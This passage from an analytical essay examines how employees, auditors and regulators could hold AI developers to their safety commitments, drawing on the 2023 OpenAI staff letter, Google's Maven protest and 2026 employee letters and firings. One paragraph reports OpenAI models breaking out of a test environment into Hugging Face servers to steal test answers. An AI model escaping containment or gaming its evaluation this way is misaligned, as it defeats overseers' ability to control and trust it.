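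Stakeholders lacked this kind of judgment in February, under which a revision can be criticised even if the company followed its own procedure. An outside scorer is well placed to make it, because anyone can compare two public texts. Hidden breaches are harder to detect, because the reviewers relied mainly on published material and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. A company that skipped a promised test and told nobody could keep its grade.

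Grades also give punishers little guidance. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need a yes-or-no answer on whether a firm has committed a breach. A customer who reads the index learns that Anthropic has retreated from a major promise and that it is the best company available. It isn't clear whether the customer should leave, and the index doesn't set a grade at which anyone should.

Stakeholders show little sign of treating the index as decisive. Its panel includes prominent researchers already worried about advanced AI, so an employee who doesn't share their concern can dismiss the result. The French developer Mistral, which failed, told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he has an interest in thinking so. Watchdog and advocacy groups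 face the same difficulty when they issue verdicts, as in the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. Because several judges use different standards, stakeholders have no single authority to coordinate on.

### Auditors with inside access

An auditor with inside access could see much more. Under its current policy, Anthropic must give outside reviewers its risk reports with almost no redactions and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its staff can't have close personal ties there. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, and it can demand a review. These rules partly secure the reviewers' neutrality.

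But Anthropic has to arrange a full review without being asked only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In February 2026 it said that none of its models required one yet, though it was running pilots. A review that the trust requests can be private, and employees might then never learn the result. The auditor's access also depends on the company's cooperation, which can be a source of conflict, as a dispute over staff contact with outside evaluators has shown.

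The reviewers also don't have to say whether Anthropic has broken a promise, which is what stakeholders need to know to punish a breach. They assess the quality of the company's reasoning and say where they disagree with it. The yearly compliance review covers only procedures, and its reviewer doesn't have to say whether a promise was broken either. A model could therefore be dangerous by the standards of one review while the company passed the other.

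Anthropic wants the reviewers' judgments to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own employees, but it describes the practice as an experiment without established organisations or procedures. In financial auditing, investors react to a qualified opinion, in which the auditor declines to fully endorse a company's accounts, partly because they know that other investors recognise it as a warning. AI auditors would need standard verdicts and a record of using them before an engineer could expect colleagues to react similarly.

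### Public authorities

Public authorities are the best candidates for the single recognised judge. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for the largest developers, but in Hadfield and Weingast's model the judge doesn't have to impose penalties itself. A court ruling that a company had broken its framework could matter mainly because employees, investors and customers would all hear of it and know that the others had too.

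However, the law leaves the problem of revision largely unsolved. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Because Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents, a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may fall outside the framework that the state enforces. The attorney general could then find the company compliant even after it dropped a commitment that its staff cared about.

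The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can investigate a company more deeply than any outside scorer because it can compel documents and testimony. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. The commission judges whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, which overlaps only partly with whether it has kept a safety commitment. An open investigation also gives stakeholders reason for suspicion but no verdict, and it could last through several releases.

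Still, the commission has treated a revision as a violation before. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, the maker of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of applying a weakened privacy policy to information that customers had provided under the old one. The company settled. The case suggests that a company can change its promises for the future, but not for people who have already relied on them. That principle might carry over to AI, though it would be harder to apply to a safety framework. Gateway's customers gave the company their data under specific terms, while a researcher who took a job because of a promise to pause might struggle to show what the company owed in return.

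Employees who sign a conditional pledge could name in it who decides whether the company has committed a breach. For example, they could promise to stop work on a release if a particular auditor publishes a finding that the company skipped a required test. They could also list the revisions to the company's commitments that they would treat as breaches. This would give them one authority and a clear rule even if the rest of the industry disagreed about both. It would work only if enough employees agreed on the auditor beforehand and the company let that auditor see what it was doing.

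## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Within five days of dismissing him, the board had agreed to take him back. The episode is strong evidence that an AI developer's staff can act together against the people in charge, but here they defeated the board that was responsible for holding the company to its mission.

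### The board and its powers

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. When OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, it described the board's fundamental responsibility as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter, a short list of commitments it had published in 2018 (OpenAI, 2023). The independent directors held no equity, and the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

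According to Fortune (2023), employees and investors in the new company had to accept this arrangement by signing an undertaking that the Charter "always comes first". OpenAI therefore had something closer to a constitution than most companies have, and a guardian with the legal power to enforce it.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The independent directors were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year before the board acted. He said he was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya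 Sutskever deposition transcript*).

### From the dismissal to the letter

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed Altman's dismissal on November 16 and announced it the next day, a Friday. Their stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he and three senior researchers quit that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

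At a company meeting after the announcement, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or "hostile takeover", according to Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, who had seen a transcript. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit otherwise. The directors still didn't publish their evidence. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with the company's safety practices.

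Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear won over the directors partly because he had taken the dangers of AI seriously, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit.

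The staff letter became public on Monday, November 20. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* printed the text, in which the signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations. They demanded that all the directors resign after appointing two new independent directors, and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a job for every OpenAI employee. They said they would do so "imminently", but the letter did not legally bind anyone to leave.

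News outlets published a running count. An early version of the same article, which AIPressRoom reposted as *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, reported 490 signatures, and Engadget quoted a journalist who counted 505. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* updated its total three times during the day. The last figure for Monday comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

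| Reported on November 20 | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports | 490 | 64% | AIPressRoom |
| Morning | 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| 11:45 am | More than 650 | 84% | Maginative |
| 2:11 pm | More than 700 | 91% | Maginative |
| 6:58 pm | 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

These figures are approximate. Another outlet had already counted 738 signatures by 5:10 pm, and the Associated Press said in *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that it could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee. Still, no plausible error would change the conclusion that the staff were nearly unanimous.

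On Monday night the board was still willing to test whether employees would quit. On Tuesday it agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. The staff didn't get everything they had demanded, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman did not immediately regain his. Bret Taylor, whom the letter had suggested as a director, became chairman, the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer. In a message published by OpenAI, Altman told employees that the company had not lost "a single employee" or customer. The three researchers who had quit on the Friday had returned, and nobody had to carry out the threat to quit.

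### How the signatures accumulated

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people join riots, strikes and other collective acts. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must have joined before that person will. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined. Without the person with threshold 1, the first person still acts, but nobody follows, because everyone else needs at least two others to go first.

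The two crowds contain almost the same people, yet everyone joins in one and only one person joins in the other, so the number who join is a poor guide to how strongly people feel. Leaders can also matter a great deal. Suppose a company has ten executives and 90 other employees, whose thresholds run from 10 to 99. If the executives do nothing, nobody signs a protest. If all ten sign together, the employee with threshold 10 signs too, then the one with threshold 11, and so on until the whole company has signed.

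OpenAI's executives signed early. Murati signed first (Field 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*), and Lightcap also signed. Sutskever's signature was probably even more persuasive, because he had helped dismiss Altman and had seen the evidence. When he signed a letter demanding his own resignation as a director, an undecided colleague could reasonably conclude that the case against Altman was weak or that the board was about to lose.

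Employees had also shown their support for Altman publicly before the letter. Over the weekend they posted hearts online, and many posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so each could see who else had done so. The published count of signatures can't explain most of them, because 490 employees, about two-thirds of the staff, had already signed when the first reports appeared. Something inside the company had persuaded them to sign.

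Microsoft's offer lowered the risk of signing. An ordinary employee could not expect one more signature to change the board's mind, so a selfish employee would have thought mainly about which side to be on afterwards. Call the loss from signing a letter that fails *l*, and the loss from refusing to sign one that succeeds *s*. If *p* is the chance of success, signing has the lower expected loss when *p* is above *l*/(*l* + *s*). Suppose *s* is 2, because the returning chief executive might remember who didn't support him, and *l* is 8, because the board might dismiss the rebels. The employee then signs only if the chance of success is above 80%. If a guaranteed job at Microsoft reduces *l* to 1, the employee signs if the chance is above a third.

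These numbers are invented, but the guarantee was real enough to matter. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft offered to match the pay of employees who followed Altman. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, made the same offer to any researcher who resigned. Employees who move together also worry less about losing colleagues and projects, which ordinarily makes a new job less attractive.

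The demands were also short enough for people to sign without settling any larger disagreement. Victor and colleagues reported that OpenAI's staff had argued about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. An employee who wanted more safety testing and one who wanted faster releases could both ask for Altman's return, but might have found it much harder to agree on a list of safety reforms.

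Finally, employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet wired the money. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Fortune's editor-in-chief called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman (Shontell, 2023). An employee who expected hundreds of colleagues to leave would also have expected OpenAI's shares to lose most of their value, so each new signature made staying less attractive.

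### Whether the staff won it themselves

The episode seems to show that employees can organise within three days and defeat the people who legally control their company. Investors and Microsoft had pressed the board all weekend without success, but the board gave way the day after the letter. Few employers could survive the loss of 97% of their staff, and Shear could not have hired replacements who knew how to train OpenAI's models.

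But investors were also increasing pressure on the same Monday. Some were exploring legal action, and others considered writing down their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that he would back Altman wherever he worked. Because these pressures coincided with the letter, nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded alone.

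The employees had help with the letter. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which became public in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. She later told a Microsoft executive that Sutskever had signed "our petition". Shontell wrote at the time that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter. Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do, so they weren't merely following instructions, but a group of engineers protesting against their own executives would lack this kind of help.

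Microsoft's help also gave it influence over the result. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for a board under Altman. They vetoed at least two, and one of the others later joined. Nadella called their input suggestions. An outside employer that makes it safe for staff to revolt may expect something in return, and here that employer was also OpenAI's largest investor.

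Sutskever, one of the directors, had badly misjudged the staff. A journalist had written that he expected employees to cheer the dismissal. Asked about this under oath, he said that he hadn't expected them to cheer, but hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". As Weingast's model implies, the staff's power couldn't deter a director who didn't know about it, but directors of AI companies have known since November 2023 that staff can have such power.

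### Loyalty to a leader

A less flattering interpretation is that OpenAI's staff had coordinated on Altman and not on the rules that were supposed to limit him. The board, as the Charter's guardian, used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive because it thought he was obstructing its oversight, and the staff overruled it. Toner testified that no single act had caused the decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her description of a "pattern of behavior" involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest.

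The best evidence for this interpretation is that the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. That would have been an odd way to defend the Charter, because Microsoft was an ordinary company whose directors had no duty to put the Charter first. The letter mentions OpenAI's mission four times but never the Charter, and it names the two people who must return. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed it, wrote that without them there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Hardin's account would predict this, since defeating the board left everyone's routines intact. The staff also acted somewhat like Myerson's court of supporters, except that they used their power to restore a leader.

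The signatories were especially angry about a remark they attributed to the board, that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something to that effect. The executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner disagreed. Her point has some support in the Charter, which promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. Many employees seem to have thought that even holding this view disqualified a director.

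Still, the staff asked for new independent directors, not for OpenAI to abolish the nonprofit or its board. They accepted a settlement that kept one of the old directors and included an outside review. They might have sincerely believed, rightly or wrongly, that the mission was safer with Altman than without him.

### The board as the violator

The signatories accused the board of undermining the mission, ignoring requests for evidence and negotiating in bad faith. If most of them believed this, the letter was a joint challenge to a transgression, much as Weingast would expect, and they disagreed with the board only about who had committed it.

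The board does not appear to have broken any written rule. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately described its reasons in its public statement. They also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The staff therefore had a fair complaint about procedure, but it rested on an ordinary expectation of fairness, not on a limit in the Charter.

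Employees might also have feared for themselves. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion among outsiders on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagined an employee wondering, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" Another replied that an ordinary employee is not a chief executive. Che and colleagues' bystander is also unsure whether she is the next victim. The worry is more plausible when a board gives no reasons, because employees can't tell what would keep them safe.

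The board had a good deal of evidence that it didn't share. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he sent it by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Much of the material came from Murati. She had told the directors about her concerns, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much those conversations had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position could influence the outcome.

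Some of the staff might have hesitated to sign if Murati had told them what she told the board, but Sutskever's memo would not necessarily have persuaded them. Sutskever admitted that he had relied heavily on what Murati told him and hadn't checked it with several of the people involved. He said he learned from the experience that first-hand knowledge is important. Employees who already admired Altman could have dismissed the memo as office grievances, and Murati herself testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

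In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the directors had issued a verdict that nobody else could use. In their letter, the employees offered a rival verdict, that the board was incompetent, which every employee could support from their own experience of a chaotic weekend.

The review is not a neutral verdict either, because two directors who took office under the settlement supervised it and the company published only a summary. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the lawyers also found the old board had acted in good faith. That finding was awkward for the employees who had signed the letter, which makes it somewhat more believable. The trial didn't settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. The jury sided with him and OpenAI in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but Musk's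 claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose.

### Money and peer pressure

Some outsiders gave a simpler explanation, that employees signed to protect the value of their shares or because everyone around them was signing. The share sale makes the first motive easy to believe, because it was probably a chance for many employees to sell shares for more money than they had ever had, and Altman's return was the obvious way to save the sale. A sale went through in early 2024.

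There is less direct evidence of why people signed. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and according to Ortutay and O'Brien he said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He may have been telling the truth, but he was one unusual signatory, and he still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified. The motives are also hard to separate, because someone who loved the work, believed in the mission and owned shares had three reasons to want the company to survive and might not have known which mattered most.

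Peer pressure could explain how a large majority grew to near-unanimity. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared the result to communist elections in which the party won 99% of the vote. Refusing to sign would in effect have put an employee on a short list of people who didn't like the boss. Only about 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, and some of them may have been on holiday. But fear of Altman's return can't easily explain the earliest signatures, because the board had told staff on Sunday night that he was not coming back.

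Data on when each employee signed could distinguish these explanations. If money was the main motive, employees with more shares to sell should have signed earlier than recent recruits who had none. Peer pressure should instead have produced signatures team by team, soon after each manager signed. OpenAI could probably check both predictions against its records, but it has not published the data. Money and pressure very likely produced some of the signatures, and nobody knows whether the letter would have had 100 or 600 without them.

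### If the dispute had been about a safety test

The letter leaves little doubt that OpenAI's staff could force out the people legally in charge of the company. Employees were so hard to replace that a believable threat to leave together, backed by powerful allies, was enough. They could also learn one another's intentions in a weekend. Evidently, a leading AI developer can meet two of the conditions for enforcing a safety commitment, which are that each punisher expects the others to act and that their joint action would hurt the company.

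Nearly everything that made the letter easy to sign would be different if the leadership had skipped a promised safety test and some employees wanted to punish it:

| | November 2023 | A skipped safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Signed first | Probably the people accused |
| Those who lose their jobs | Microsoft had promised to hire them all together | Rivals might hire them one at a time |
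| Employees' shares | Winning would protect a sale | Winning might delay a profitable release |
| The offence | A dismissal that everyone had seen | An omission that few people know about |
| The remedy | Bring back two people | Stop a release until experts are satisfied |

Employees would also have different incentives to join a protest against a sitting chief executive. In November 2023, those who refused to sign risked displeasing a returning one. Without that risk, *s* is close to zero, and an employee who cares only about personal consequences never signs, however likely the protest is to succeed. Others sign only if the value they put on having stood up for the commitment, *m*, is greater than *l*(1 − *p*). If they would lose 8 from failure and see an even chance of success, *m* has to be above 4. If a guaranteed job elsewhere reduced that loss to 1, *m* would only have to be above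 0.5. A standing offer to hire anyone who left over a documented safety breach might therefore do more for enforcement than a stronger sense of duty among the staff.

Even a complete account of that weekend would not show how large *m* was. Lightcap had told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices, and on Monday Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". Employees who believed them were not choosing between their shares and a safety commitment. The 747 signatures are therefore poor evidence of whether the staff would have tolerated a breach or punished it.

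A few people did know of an allegation that touched on safety. A section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a senior colleague Jason Kwon's view of the DSB, OpenAI's internal board for reviewing the safety of new releases. The dispute concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever later testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, but in November 2023 he thought he knew. Murati was the source of the allegation, and both she and Sutskever signed the letter. Sutskever still thought in 2026 that executives couldn't achieve anything great without correct information, but he had put his life into OpenAI and didn't want to see it destroyed.

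## Employees and safety complaints since 2018

Employees of AI companies have protested many times since 2018 about weapons, safety and their own freedom to speak. Among the best-known cases, a large group threatened to stop work only at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff were defending their chief executive. A successful protest at Google came closest to punishing an employer over an ethical question.

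### Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to end the company's part in it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. The number of signatories later rose to about 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

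The signatories were fewer than 5% of the staff, and they made no threats in their letter. But Google was also losing the cooperation of people it needed. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature for sensitive military work, and that managers postponed it. Dragu and Polborn's theory implies that a few such refusals can stop a leader who depends on administrators. Giving way would also cost Google little revenue. Leaked emails suggested that Maven might eventually bring in $250 million a year, about 0.2% of what Google's parent company earned in revenue in 2017.

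Google dropped its prohibition on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Some employees complained on internal message boards, and that April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the change. Google did not restore the pledge. By 2025 employees had more reason to fear for their jobs, because Google had fired dozens of people the year before after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The market for military AI had also grown much larger. The pledge was more than six years old, but its age seems to have given it little of the protection Hardin would expect, perhaps because nobody has to build a routine around a prohibition.

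### What people leaving OpenAI could say

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within days of the report, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. It then began releasing former employees from the promise.

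OpenAI backed down without any threat of a walkout. Every employee with shares was a potential victim, so the staff who stayed had a selfish reason to care how the company treated those who left. This made the issue unusually easy for employees to unite around.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. According to The Hill, six of the 13 were anonymous, and the group wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to support "a culture of open criticism". The signatories attached no penalty if companies refused. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes OpenAI's reply that "rigorous debate is crucial" and notes that the company had created an anonymous hotline.

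Platformer also complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the press that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories wrote in the letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. If that was true, the agreements were making the complaint look weaker than it was. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the signatories were withholding details or had none to give.

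Meanwhile, the people most likely to complain were leaving. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, followed by Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems much smarter than people. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. He thought they had each given up without coordinating.

### The Pentagon letters of 2026

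In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI developers to accept "any lawful use" of their models in classified work. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI then published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse too. The employees accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The situation they described resembles the one in Weingast's theory, with the Pentagon as the sovereign and the companies as the groups.

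The organisers verified signatures and let people sign anonymously. The list grew quickly:

| When | Signatures | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | More than 200 | More than 40 |
| Soon afterwards | More than 450 | More than 50 |
| By March 10 | Nearly 900 | Nearly 100 |

The middle row comes from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* and the final total from Fortune (2026). OpenAI had somewhat fewer than 10,000 employees at the time, so about 1% of them signed. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes a wider campaign, which workers at Amazon and Microsoft joined.

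Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. But according to Hvylya, summarising a report in The Atlantic, he was already negotiating with the Pentagon and announced a deal hours after Anthropic's agreement fell apart. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI's ideas for enforcing the limits included keeping its models in the cloud and having researchers with security clearances track how the Pentagon used them. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

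Employees could learn from the letter where their colleagues stood, but not what any of them would do if their leaders signed. The letter also left room for disagreement about what counted as giving in. An employee who trusted OpenAI's safeguards could think the company had kept to the limits, but Kalinowski plainly disagreed.

### A letter that the leaders signed

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28, 2026, drew more signatures than "We Will Not Be Divided". Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.

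Reports of how many OpenAI employees signed the open letter range from 330 to 394 because people counted a growing list at different times. A copy saved on July 28 in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 330 of them from OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a count of 350 from the same evening. Willison reports a total of 1,324 by early August, and an October letter by three former OpenAI employees gives the figure of 394. OpenAI employees made up 29% of the signatures in the first count, and 394 is about 30% of 1,324, so the figures are consistent. The counts of 330 and 350 are right for the first day, and 394 is the best estimate for the later list.

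The count of 350 was 3.3% of the 10,473 OpenAI employees then listed on LinkedIn, and 394 would be 3.8%. At Anthropic the first-day share was 9.8%. Both shares are far below the 97% of OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter, even though signing in July was much safer. The July letter was no threat to Altman. Both companies endorsed it, and he said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

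The week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this, though it had deactivated the more capable model and restricted access to it. The public letter about AI risk that hundreds of OpenAI employees signed didn't mention this pledge, even though it might have applied at the time. The employees may have thought OpenAI was responding adequately, or they may have pressed for more in private.

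The signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noticed from their published comments. In statements collected by thezvi, one OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping", while a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Thezvi praised the wording because people with such different views could sign it. But Carroll can't learn from a letter like this how many of the other signatories would join a protest against OpenAI.

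### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

Most of the employees who took the strongest action acted alone. In one week of February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter about "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither set conditions for returning. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI also left that week, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes their departures as amicable, so not every departure was a protest.

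Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In early October David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should be run as carefully as nuclear power plants. He still speaks well of his former colleagues in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), describing them as smart people who "try to make good choices".

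At about the same time, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

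Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had the support of senior people at OpenAI and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking to the press.

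Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have broken a written policy while working in ways their managers had encouraged, especially during an investigation for which, they say, OpenAI was still making up the rules. Nobody outside the company can tell without seeing the policies and the findings. A colleague deciding whether to speak to METR faces the same uncertainty, and the safest response is to say less. Wang told OpenAI's staff that others would follow unless they took a stand. Axios's late-November report on the unrest at OpenAI and Anthropic relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

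### Who was threatened with what

| Action | Aimed at | Threat to stop work | Joint or one by one | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Maven letter, 2018 | Employer | None in the letter, but some refused tasks or resigned | Joint | Google let the contract lapse and made the weapons pledge |
| Complaints over OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Employer | None | Mostly one by one | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
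| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | Employers | None | Joint, 13 people | OpenAI welcomed debate |
| Resignations, February 2026 | Employers and the public | None; they had already left | One by one | No clear concession |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Employers | None | Joint | OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US government | None | Joint | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
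| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Employers and the public | None; he had already left | One by one | Wide publicity |
| Letter from OpenAI's dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Former employer | None; OpenAI had already fired them | Joint, three people | OpenAI defended the firings |

None of these was a joint action aimed at the employer and backed by an explicit threat to stop work. The dismissed researchers came closest to defending a specific safety commitment. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, but they had already lost their jobs and so could not threaten to stop work.

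The table includes only cases that became public, so it may understate how much influence staff have. For example, it would not include a case where an executive dropped a plan because the safety team objected in a meeting.

### How each exit affects the next protest

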